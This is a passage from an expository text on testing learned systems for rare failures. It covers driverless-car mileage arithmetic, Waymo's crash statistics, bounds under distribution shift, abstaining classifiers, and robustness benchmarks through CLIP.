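Road deaths are more common than the failures aviation engineers worry about, but still rare enough to make testing slow. Kalra and Paddock calculated the test mileage driverless cars would need in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the US research organisation RAND. Crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. By the zero-failure formula, a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

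The minimum test is 275 million miles without a death, and safe cars would often fail it. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers has only a 5% chance of passing, and one twice as safe has a 22% chance.

Showing a modest improvement takes much longer, because the tester has to tell two similar rates apart. Kalra and Paddock's formula for the number of miles is

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (h − λ))²

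where h is the human rate and λ is the car's true rate. The constant 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting an improvement that really exists. The gap h − λ is squared, so halving it roughly quadruples the mileage. For a car with 20% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, the answer is 11 billion miles. For one with 5% fewer, it is 215 billion, which would take the hundred cars nearly 10,000 years.

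Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so fewer miles are enough. The table gives Kalra and Paddock's results at 95% confidence.

| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles without any, to show a rate no higher | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to estimate that rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
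| Miles to show a rate 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before sale, and recommended adding methods such as simulation and accelerated testing. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), Zhao, Strigini and colleagues applied conservative Bayesian inference to the same problem. With the formula given earlier, an assessor who is 90% sure beforehand that a car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, while one who is 10% sure needs 476 million.

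Large improvements are much easier to demonstrate than modest ones. A car that reduced deaths by 80% would have an 87% chance of passing a test of about 580 million miles that allowed up to two deaths.

### Waymo's record

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles. Waymo, the company that grew out of that project, now runs driverless taxis. According to its safety page, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta by the end of June 2026. That spring the fleet was driving more than 4 million miles a week, around ten times as much as RAND's hypothetical fleet of a hundred cars.

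Waymo compares its crashes with an estimate for human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. It reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury, 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The comparison includes crashes that other drivers caused.

The published differences imply about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,024. For crashes causing serious injury or death, they imply 3 where human drivers would have had 58. If the human estimate is right, random variation in the count of 3 would still leave the reduction in these crashes between 85% and 99%. A company with a large fleet can therefore test for failures this rare, though collecting the miles required public operation.

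An independent study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), supports the general result. It compared Waymo's cars with human drivers from 2021 to 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. The comparison was difficult mainly because companies had to report almost any contact to the federal government, even a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park, while people report only some of their crashes to the police. The researchers narrowed 1,692 federal records to 736 relevant incidents, read each description, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159.

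Of these crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars operating without a driver, in about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers on the same types of road in the same areas, a reduction of 68% (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%). Injury crashes were 81% less frequent. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 3% higher in Austin, where it had driven little. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

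#### Is a conclusion about deaths possible yet?

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. Public accounts describe at least three fatal crashes involving its driverless cars. The crash tracker Humanoid Liability lists one in San Francisco in January 2025, when a Tesla travelling at about 95 miles per hour hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo. In another, in Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo that was slowing to turn into a car park. The motorcyclist fell into the path of another car and later died, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026). Waymo reported that its car was yielding to a pedestrian (Platform Aeronaut, *NHTSA SGO crash report*).

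The third crash was in Dallas in August 2026. Alvarez (2026) reports in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* that an SUV struck a pedestrian and threw him into the side of a Waymo that had slowed to about 5 miles per hour. The 271.3 million miles cover neither that date nor that city, so they include two known fatal crashes.

Two deaths are too few to show whether the fleet is safer than human drivers. At RAND's benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance, and a fleet exactly as safe as they are would have had two or fewer 43% of the time.

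But RAND's figure counts deaths, while Waymo counts its cars' involvement in crashes. If two cars collide and one person dies, that is one death but two involvements. Teoh and colleagues report a more comparable figure of 4,895 human involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, human drivers would have had about six involvements over Waymo's mileage, and a fleet no safer than they are would have had a 6% chance of two or fewer. This is weak evidence that Waymo's cars are safer, since one more fatal crash missed by public accounts would raise the 6% to 15%. The human figure also includes more driving on fast roads, where crashes are more likely to kill, so it probably overstates how many fatal crashes to expect on Waymo's routes.

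If Waymo's cars reduce deaths by 80%, showing it would take the 580 million miles calculated above. At 4 million miles a week, the fleet would reach that total around the end of 2027. Showing a 20% improvement at the same pace would take more than 50 years.

### When the arithmetic does not apply

#### Recognising a failure

The formulas assume that the tester notices every failure. If the tester notices only half of them, the bound doubles from 3/n to 6/n. Serious crashes are hard to miss, but a program that overlooks a tumour on an X-ray produces the same output as it would for a healthy patient. The tester needs a more reliable answer to compare the output with, such as a later biopsy. If one in 1,000 of those answers is wrong, the tester will count many correct outputs as failures, and will have to recheck them before the test can show an error rate of one in 10,000.

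Someone also has to decide which crashes to count. Police records cover only vehicles that were hit, so Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. One such crash happened in October 2025, when a Waymo that had entered a freeway by mistake stopped in a traffic lane. According to Understanding AI, an SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet.

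A count of every crash includes many that the system could hardly have prevented. Understanding AI reviewed 78 Waymo crashes that caused an injury or deployed an airbag, and in 48 of them another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. Counting only the crashes that Waymo caused would come closer to measuring the software's failure rate, but it would leave fewer events and require judgements about blame, often based on Waymo's own descriptions of the crashes.

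#### A fair human benchmark

Waymo estimates that human drivers in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put the figure at 1.27. Waymo's figure is higher partly because it includes an allowance for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busy streets where Waymo's cars spend most of their time. Each benchmark is paired with its own way of counting Waymo's crashes, and the two comparisons give reductions in the crash rate of 90% and 76%, respectively. Comparing Waymo's own count with the Teoh benchmark would give a reduction of only 47%. The choice of benchmark can therefore matter far more than the statistical uncertainty.

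Injuries are harder to compare because some driverless cars are empty. About half of the Waymos in the IIHS sample had nobody inside, so fewer people could be hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) measured this effect across several driverless-car companies. Among crashes above a minimum severity, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured somebody, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. The share was 44% for driverless cars with passengers, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the difference between driverless cars and human drivers. Empty cars cannot explain why driverless cars have a lower rate of crashes of all severities. The public benefits when fewer people are in cars that crash, but the injuries avoided this way are not evidence of better driving.

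Kalra and Paddock note that the fatality rate for human driving fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. That rate includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a self-driving car can beat the average and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person.

#### Independent tests

Thirty thousand pictures give the bound of one in 10,000 only if each was drawn independently. Suppose they are frames from 300 video clips, each showing one pedestrian for 100 frames. If the detector nearly always gets a whole clip right or a whole clip wrong, the tester effectively has 300 tests, and the bound is one in 100.

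Cars in a fleet run the same software, so a single fault can affect many of them at once. In April 2026, Apollo Go's robotaxis stopped throughout Wuhan, China, some of them on freeways, and Understanding AI reports that this seems to have caused several crashes. Millions of uneventful miles spread over many cars are weak evidence about the chance of such an event. The relevant sample size is the number of days or software updates without one.

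#### Unchanged software

A test result applies to the version that was tested. Waymo combines miles from all its software releases, arguing that smaller groups would have too little statistical power. In *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, objects that the cars may now differ from those that drove many of the recorded miles. The combined figures describe an average over past versions. If a new release came out at the start of April 2026, it would have driven about 50 million miles by the end of June. If no one died in those miles, they would show only that the death rate was below 6 per 100 million miles, a limit more than five times RAND's human benchmark.

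In 2021, Salako, Strigini and Zhao proposed a partial remedy in which the developer carries forward evidence from the old version as prior knowledge, together with a stated degree of confidence that the new version is no worse. The developer must justify that confidence for each update. Retraining makes this hard because it can change a network's response to any input, including inputs the old version handled well.

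Repeated attempts cause a related problem. Suppose a developer tests a system, finds a failure, changes something and restarts the test, until one version passes. If the changes achieve nothing and the true failure rate is exactly 3/n, each attempt still has a 5% chance of passing. After 14 attempts, the chance that at least one has passed is 51%. A buyer who sees only the final run would think the evidence was much stronger than it is.

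#### A stable distribution

The bound also assumes that future inputs will come from the same distribution as the tests, but Waymo's inputs have changed. In its previous update, which covered 220 million miles through March 2026, Waymo (2026) reports that its operating environment "changed substantially" as it expanded to airports and added Atlanta to the analysis, while crash rates stayed low. Similar results in different cities are some evidence that crash rates will be low in the next city too.

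This evidence is strongest for common events. In Atlanta, Waymo had no crashes with serious injuries in 5.4 million miles, but human drivers would have averaged only about 1.2 over that distance, and a fleet exactly as safe as they are would still have had none 30% of the time. The records also don't cover every condition. Waymo notes that its current cities get no appreciable snow, and its published comparison covers only surface streets, so its 271.3 million miles don't bound the failure rate on freeways. The company suspended driverless freeway rides in November 2026 after its cars had repeatedly entered construction zones.

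## Do test results carry over when the inputs change?

Suppose a developer tests a pedestrian detector on three million random pictures from a warm city and it makes no mistakes. The zero-failure formula then gives 95% confidence that its failure rate there is below one in a million. But the detector fails on every picture of fresh snow, which appears in only 2 of every 10 million pictures in that city. Three million tests contain 0.6 such pictures on average, so the chance of drawing none is e^−0.6, or 55%. The developer then sells the detector in a city where 1% of pictures show fresh snow. Its failure rate there is at least 1%, ten thousand times the bound from the first city.

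The bound may have been correct, because snow adds only one failure per five million pictures in the warm city. But the density ratio changed. This ratio is how many times more probable an input is in deployment than in testing, and for snow it is 0.01/0.0000002 = 50,000.

A test result carries over if this ratio has a limit. If no input is more than Λ times as probable in deployment as in testing, and the correct answers stay the same, the deployment failure rate is at most Λ times the test failure rate. With a limit of 10, three million passing tests still show a deployment failure rate below 1 in 100,000. With a limit of 50,000, they show only that the rate is below 5%. That bound holds for the snowy city, but it is too weak to be much use to a buyer. Restoring the bound of one in a million with that limit would take 150 billion passing tests.

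### Reweighting the test results

A tester who knows the density ratio of each input can do better than assume the worst. Importance weighting multiplies each test result by the weight w, the density ratio of its input, and then takes the average:

estimated deployment failure rate = (sum of the weights of the failed tests) / n

The earlier detector missed a pedestrian in 1 of 1,000 daytime pictures and 20 of 1,000 night pictures. Night made up 5% of the test pictures but half of the fleet's driving, so each night picture gets a weight of 0.5/0.05 = 10 and each daytime picture a weight of 0.5/0.95 = 0.53. In 1,000 test pictures, the detector misses on average 0.95 pedestrians by day and one at night. Weighting these misses gives 0.95 × 0.53 + 1 × 10 = 10.5 per 1,000, which is the fleet's true miss rate.

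The estimate is less precise than the number of tests suggests, because it depends mainly on the few night pictures. The effective sample size is roughly the number of pictures drawn directly from deployment that would give the same precision. Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020), in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*, show that for large n it is about

n / (1 + χ²)

where 1 + χ² is the average squared weight over the test distribution. If the two distributions are identical, every weight is 1 and χ² is zero. In the night example, the average squared weight is 0.05 × 10² + 0.95 × 0.53² = 5.3, so 30,000 test pictures are worth about 5,700.

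For the snowy city, 1 + χ² is about 501, so three million tests have an effective sample size of about 6,000. Even that number overstates the chance of finding the failure. Six thousand pictures taken in the snowy city would include about 60 with snow, whereas the three million test pictures include 0.6 on average. The effective sample size describes the typical error of a weighted average, so a tester can't simply substitute it for n in the zero-failure formula.

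Testers often calculate the effective sample size from the weights in their own sample, which can hide the problem completely. In the 55% of cases where the sample contains no snow, every picture has the same weight, so the effective sample size comes out as the full three million. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015) warns that checks based on how much the weights vary within the sample are inherently unreliable.

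The average squared weight can be infinite. Suppose temperatures follow bell curves with the same average in testing and deployment, but with a standard deviation of 10 degrees in testing and 15 in deployment. Every temperature is possible in both, yet the weights of extreme temperatures grow so fast that χ² is infinite. *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, by Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, gives guarantees for unbounded weights only when the average squared weight is finite.

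Small shifts in many conditions can also greatly reduce the effective sample size. If a condition such as rain occurs in 20% of test inputs and 40% of deployment inputs, 1 + χ² is only 1.25. With twenty such independent conditions, it is 1.25^20, or about 87, and 30,000 tests have an effective sample size of about 350. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Maia Polo and Vicente, 2020) proves that taking more features of the input into account never raises the effective sample size, and recommends reducing the number of features first. That is sensible for features that don't affect failures, but a tester who drops snow also loses the correction for it.

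Reweighting the test results doesn't help with inputs that the tests could never contain, because calculating their weight would require dividing by their frequency in the tests, which is zero. If the test pictures all show daylight and the fleet does half its driving at night, a daytime miss rate of 1 in 1,000 is consistent with any overall miss rate from 0.05% to 50.05%.

Reweighting also fails if the correct answers change. *Available Guardrails* (2026) reports experiments on a system that classifies users' requests and may decline to answer. When requests outside its scope rose to 30% of the total, its precision, the share of its answers that were right, fell to 75.3%. Exact reweighting restored precision to 93.5%, though the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. When the requests stayed the same but the correct answers changed, every density ratio was 1, so reweighting had no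 effect.

### A bound that allows for new inputs

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that does not require the two sets of inputs to overlap. In words, the deployment error is at most the test error, plus a distance between the two distributions, plus the error of the best joint rule. In symbols,

error_deploy(h) ≤ error_test(h) + ½d + λ

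Here h is the rule the system has learned, and H is the class of rules it could have learned. The best joint rule, h*, is the one in H with the lowest total of test error and deployment error, and λ is that total. The divergence d is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of rules in H, between how often the two rules disagree in testing and how often they disagree in deployment.

The proof compares h with h*. On a deployment input, h can be wrong only if h* is wrong or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most ½d higher in deployment than in testing. In testing, they disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. Adding these probabilities gives the bound. If the test error is 1%, ½d is 4% and λ is 2%, the deployment error is at most 7%.

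A tester can measure the test error with labelled test data. Estimating the distance d requires only unlabelled inputs from both testing and deployment. One approach is to train a classifier to tell the two sets apart. If it does little better than guessing, that suggests d is small. Estimating λ generally requires labelled deployment data, because λ depends on the correct answers for those inputs.

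The bound is also too loose for rare failures. Estimating d from a finite sample adds a margin that grows with the flexibility of H, usually measured by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that rules in H can label in every possible way. For a class with a VC dimension of only 10, a million unlabelled inputs from each distribution leave a margin of about 7 percentage points. Neural networks are usually far more flexible. A network class might well contain two detectors that agree on every daytime picture and disagree on every night picture. For a move from day to night, ½d would then be 100%, and the bound would allow any error rate, even for a detector that makes no errors at night.

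*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) tightened the guarantee by giving the learner a goal other than minimizing its own training error. The learner looks for a rule h that, on deployment inputs, disagrees with each rule f in H no more often than f was wrong in training. This requires labelled training data and unlabelled deployment inputs. If h meets that condition exactly, it disagrees with h* no more often than h* was wrong in training, so its deployment error is at most λ. When there is no shift and the best rule in H is wrong 2% of the time, the older guarantee for such learners allowed an error rate of 6%, and the new one allows 4%. The bound still depends on λ, however, which cannot be observed.

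### Why no algorithm can avoid the assumptions

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that even a cleverer algorithm needs both a small d and a small λ, including when the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same.

In one of their examples, a sensor returns whole numbers from 0 to 1,000, and H contains only rules with a single cut-off. In testing, the sensor returns only odd numbers, and the correct answer is always "clear". In deployment, it returns only even numbers, and the correct answer is always "obstacle". The relation between number and answer never changes, because no number occurs in both settings. The distance is also tiny, because any interval contains almost the same share of the odd numbers as of the even ones. Yet a rule that always answers "clear" is right on every test input and wrong on every deployment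 input. The bound still holds because λ is close to 100%.

The general proof uses two worlds that have the same labelled training data and the same unlabelled deployment inputs, but opposite correct answers in deployment. A learner cannot tell which world it is in. Any rule that is right about a deployment input in one world is wrong about it in the other, so its error rates in the two worlds add up to 100%. For any learner and any amount of data, there is therefore a world in which it has at least a 50% chance of being wrong on at least half the deployment inputs. Such pairs of worlds exist with a small d, and others exist with a small λ. Both results hold even when the relation between inputs and answers is the same in training and deployment.

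Retraining on examples reweighted to match the deployment inputs can go badly wrong. Suppose training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct answer is "obstacle" from 0.7 to 0.9 and "clear" everywhere else. The learner can only choose a cut-off, with "clear" below it and "obstacle" above it. The best cut-off for the training data is 0.7, which gives wrong answers above 0.9. If all deployment inputs lie above 0.9, reweighting moves the cut-off to 1 and turns a rule that is always wrong into one that is always right. But if the correct answer above 0.9 is "obstacle" in deployment, the learner sees the same data and makes the same change, which replaces a rule that was always right with one that is always wrong.

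### Guarantees for systems that may abstain

The results above concern systems that must answer every time. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues proved in *Beyond Perturbations* (2020) that a system can have a low error rate under any change of inputs if it may decline to answer some of them. Their algorithm, Rejectron, first fits a rule h to labelled training data. It then searches the set of candidate rules, H, for one that agrees with h on the training data but disagrees with it on many inputs in a batch of unlabelled deployment data. The system cannot tell from the training data which rule is right, so it declines every input on which they disagree. Rejectron repeats the search until it finds no such rule.

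This works on the assumption that H contains the correct rule. That rule agrees with h on the training data, so if h were still wrong on many of the accepted inputs, the correct rule would be a rival and the search would not have stopped. The guarantee also covers inputs that an attacker chooses after studying h. If an attacker finds one picture that fools the system and submits it thousands of times, h and the correct rule disagree on all those copies, and the search can find that disagreement.

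The guarantee requires a great deal of data. With a VC dimension of 10 and a million inputs from each distribution, it limits wrong answers to 6.8% of deployment inputs and abstentions to 3.4% of inputs from the training distribution. Reducing the limit on wrong answers to 1 in 10,000 would take about 900 billion inputs from each distribution. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that, for some classes of rules, errors and abstentions together cannot shrink faster than the square root of 1/n, where n is the number of inputs. Without a shift, errors can shrink roughly in proportion to 1/n.

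The abstention rate in deployment has no fixed limit. If the system abstains on 0.1% of training inputs, then inputs that are at most ten times as probable in deployment as in training can add abstentions on at most 1% of deployment inputs. The system may abstain on all other inputs. A detector trained without snow could satisfy the guarantee by abstaining whenever there is snow, which is safe only if the car can respond sensibly when its detector abstains.

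The assumption that H contains a perfect rule also matters. If the best rule is wrong on a fraction η of inputs in both settings, no algorithm can guarantee a combined rate of errors and abstentions much below √η. For example, if the best rule is wrong on 1 in 10,000 inputs, the combined rate can still be on the order of 1 in 100.

Recent work has mostly made abstention faster to compute. Rejectron relies on a procedure that finds the rule in H with the fewest errors on any given dataset, and for many classes nobody knows a fast one. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gave the first complete algorithms that stay efficient as inputs get larger, for simple classes such as halfspaces, which separate two answers with a flat boundary. In *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026) extended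 fast algorithms to several more classes. They also state the trade-off between errors and abstentions more precisely. If the system may decline a fraction r of familiar inputs, their upper limit on deployment errors includes the training errors of the best rules divided by r. If those training errors total 0.2%, they add 20 percentage points to the limit when r is 1% and 2 points when r is 10%.

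*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extended the idea to policies that act over time. The learner is given an expert's observations and actions in the training environment, but only the expert's observations in the new one, like dashcam footage with no record of the steering. It selects one policy that matches all the demonstrations, plus a small set of others that also match, called validators. The policy acts as long as every validator would choose the same action, and stops at the first disagreement. Goel, Pei and Wang prove that the policy rarely stops in the training environment, and that in the new one it does only slightly worse than the expert before it stops.

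This avoids the problem of a policy drifting into situations where it has no guidance, but somebody must first record an expert acting in the new environment. The guarantee also covers only what happens before the policy stops, so a car that stopped in a freeway lane would satisfy it regardless of what happened next.

### Accepting or rejecting a whole deployment

In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) proposed an approach closer to certification. The learner examines labelled training data and unlabelled deployment inputs, then either accepts the deployment and supplies a rule or rejects it. With high probability, any rule it supplies must have low error in deployment, and it must accept if the training and deployment inputs have the same distribution. The approach assumes nothing about the deployment inputs.

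In one method, the learner calculates the average of each input feature, each product of two features, and so on up to products of k features, and rejects the deployment if any average differs much from its training value. This works for rules that fit closely between two polynomials, one never above the rule and one never below it. The average gap between the polynomials depends only on the averages the learner checked. If the gap was small in training and those averages match, it must also be small in deployment, even if deployment includes inputs that never occurred in training.

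The number of averages soon becomes impractical for images. A small colour picture contains 3,072 numbers, so with k = 4 there are 3.7 trillion averages. Klivans and colleagues also prove that for some classes of rules, the running time must grow exponentially with the number of features, far faster than the time needed to learn the same rules without a shift.

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gave the first efficient algorithms of this kind for neural networks. For a standard type of network with one hidden layer, the running time grows polynomially if the training inputs are bounded and meet a further technical condition. For general networks with more layers, the running time grows exponentially with the number of neurons in the first layer, which makes the algorithms too slow for the networks in today's cars and chatbots.

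Even with an efficient test, the error guarantee depends on λ, the lowest combined error that any single rule in the class achieves across the two settings, unless some rule is perfect in both. Klivans and colleagues prove that some dependence on λ is unavoidable. A learner can also reject a harmless change, because the basic definition doesn't require it to accept unless the training and test distributions are identical.

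### Declaring the shifts in advance

A developer can also declare a set of possible shifts and calculate the worst failure rate over that set, which statisticians call a distributionally robust bound. The developer doesn't need to know which shift in the set will occur. For example, if the set contains every mixture of day and night driving with up to 60% at night, the earlier detector's worst miss rate is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 20 = 12.4 per 1,000.

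Whether test results carry over depends heavily on how the developer describes the set. The table shows how high the deployment failure rate could be if the test failure rate is one in a million and the correct answers do not change.

| Declared limit on the shift | Highest possible failure rate in deployment |
|---|---|
| No input becomes more than 10 times as probable | 1 in 100,000 |
| χ² is at most 1 | about 1 in 1,000 |
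| No set of inputs gains more than 1 percentage point of probability | about 1 in 100 |
| No limit | every input |

A shift with χ² = 1 only halves the effective sample size, but it can make a very rare failure a thousand times as likely. χ² averages over all inputs, so a kind of input that makes up a millionth of the tests hardly affects it until that kind becomes much more common. For rare failures, a limit on the density ratio is therefore much more useful than a limit on an overall distance such as χ².

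Other bounds replace the density ratio with an assumption about the system. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) derives a limit on the added error from a computable measure of the shift, under stated conditions on the model's regularity and complexity. A typical regularity condition is that the loss, a numerical score for how bad an output is, changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. If the shift moves inputs by an average distance δ, the average loss then rises by at most L × δ. This bound can cover inputs that never appeared in testing, but only if they are close to inputs that did. Snow, for example, changes most of a picture's pixels, so δ would be large.

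Driverless taxis show how much a declared set can matter. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, used 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas to predict crash rates in cities Waymo had not entered. The predictions depend on an assumption about how much cities differ. Under a standard default, the predicted range for a new city spanned several orders of magnitude, so Jang used a narrower assumption. If the logarithm of the crash rate varies between cities with a standard deviation of 1, a new city's rate could easily be seven times the typical rate or one-seventh of it. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the factor is 2.7. Four cities are too few to establish which value is right, so the width of the predicted range comes largely from the assumption.

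Without labelled deployment data, any figure for the deployment failure rate depends on two assumptions. The first is that the correct answer for each input stays the same, or that the answers change by no more than a stated amount. The second is that the inputs that make the system fail either do not become more common than a stated limit allows, or are close enough to tested inputs for a regularity condition to cover them. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) recommends stating the assumed relation between the test and deployment settings before choosing a method, and concludes that if the shift is unrestricted, only labelled data from the new setting can supply the missing information.

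A small labelled sample is enough to expose a large problem. In the snowy city, 300 randomly chosen pictures would have a 95% chance of including one with snow, and so of revealing the failure that three million tests elsewhere had probably missed. Re-establishing the bound of one in a million would still take three million new pictures. They would also have to come from the right season, because a sample collected in July would contain no snow.

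## What has happened when learned systems met unfamiliar inputs?

Researchers have collected labelled data from many new settings and measured how much worse learned systems perform on it. Much of the early work used ImageNet, a large photograph collection whose standard task is to assign each picture to one of 1,000 classes.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a second ImageNet test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. The new set, ImageNetV2, contained 10,000 new photographs, again mostly of ordinary objects and animals. The classifiers they tested were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on it than on the original test set, even though nobody had intended a distribution shift.

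Most of that drop came from how the new set was built. Recht and colleagues tried to match the original set's difficulty by asking several people whether each picture fitted its label, then choosing pictures with approval rates similar to the original's. With only a few judgements per picture, some poor pictures got high approval by luck, so the new set was harder than its approval rates suggested. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues corrected for this in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), leaving only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop they studied unexplained.

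Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) made ImageNet-C by applying 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, digital noise and artificial fog, to the ImageNet test pictures at five levels of severity. ResNet-50, a standard network of the time, got about 76% of the clean pictures right but only about 39% of the damaged ones. Newer networks did better on damaged pictures than older ones, but mainly because they were more accurate in general, and damage still reduced their accuracy by almost as much.

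Artificial damage is convenient because the correct labels are already known, but it may not resemble what happens in use. WILDS, the collection by Koh and colleagues, contains naturally occurring shifts. Its tumour detector was right on 93% of held-out images from the hospitals that supplied its training data and on 70% of images from a new hospital, where guessing would have scored 50%. A classifier of toxic online comments was right on 92% of comments overall, but on only 56% in its worst group, with groups defined by a comment's label and the demographic group it mentioned.

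By then, many researchers had proposed training methods meant to improve performance in new domains. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared them under equal conditions on DomainBed, a suite of seven datasets, each divided into domains such as photographs and cartoons. They trained on all but one domain and tested on the one left out. No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point in average accuracy. Some earlier gains had probably come from weak baselines, or from using the test domain to choose settings, which a developer cannot do when the new domain is unknown.

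### Accuracy on the line

Accuracy falls under shift, but often predictably. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared many models on familiar and shifted versions of the same task, including recognising animals in pictures from new camera traps and classifying land use in newer satellite images. They plotted each model's accuracy on the shifted version against its accuracy on the familiar one, and the points often lay close to a straight line, regardless of model type or length of training.

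The line is straight after a change of scale. Let Φ⁻¹(p) be the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it. The relation is then

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + b

where a and b depend on the pair of datasets. If a is 1 and b is −0.5, a model with 90% ordinary accuracy gets 78% under the shift, and one with 99% gets 96.6%. The better model still has fewer failures, but the shift multiplies its failure rate by 3.4 and the other model's by only 2.2. If the same line held for a model that fails once in a million inputs, its failure rate would rise about tenfold. The benchmarks measure error rates of several per cent or more, so they provide no evidence that it does.

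A tester normally needs labelled data from the new setting to fit the line. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found a partial way around this in *Agreement-on-the-Line*. They measured how often pairs of networks gave the same answer, which requires no labels. Where accuracy followed a line, agreement usually followed almost the same line, so a tester could estimate a and b from unlabelled inputs. The impossibility results in the previous section still apply, because this pattern was observed in past data and may not hold in a new setting.

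Miller and colleagues found exceptions in the hospital images and some kinds of artificial noise, which did not fit a clear line. *Aggregation Hides OOD Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a more worrying pattern within benchmarks that do fit one. They used a search method to select subsets of the shifted test data, some containing more than half of the test set, on which models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse. Because the search looked for such subsets, it shows that they exist, not how often users would meet one. Still, a buyer who chooses the model with the best ordinary score may get the worst one for a particular group of inputs.

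### Equal scores, different behaviour

Models that score the same on ordinary test data can also perform very differently when the inputs shift. A random seed usually sets a model's starting parameters and the order in which it sees the training data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 ResNet-50 models that differed only in the seed. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary ImageNet pictures and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones, where accuracy averaged about 20%.

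D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification, because many rules fit the training data and the held-out test data equally well. The seed mattered more for some shifts than for others. On photographs of objects in odd positions, all 50 copies did about equally badly.

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to classify whether one sentence follows from another. On the ordinary test, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They then tested the copies on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%. Testing each copy on a few dozen such pairs would have been enough to identify the worst ones.

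### Why was CLIP more robust?

If accuracy under shift normally follows a line, a more robust model should sit above it. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) call the distance above the line effective robustness. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, they tested 204 ImageNet models and found that most techniques designed to improve robustness gave little or no protection against natural shifts, even when they helped with artificial damage to images. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data.

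In 2021, OpenAI published CLIP, a model far above the line. CLIP was trained to match pictures with their captions, using 400 million pairs collected from the internet. To classify a picture, it compares the picture with a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", so it needs no training on the labelled ImageNet pictures. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) compared CLIP with ResNet-101, an ordinary network that had the same accuracy on ImageNet. The table gives the percentage of pictures each model classified correctly.

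| Test pictures | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3 | 70.1 |
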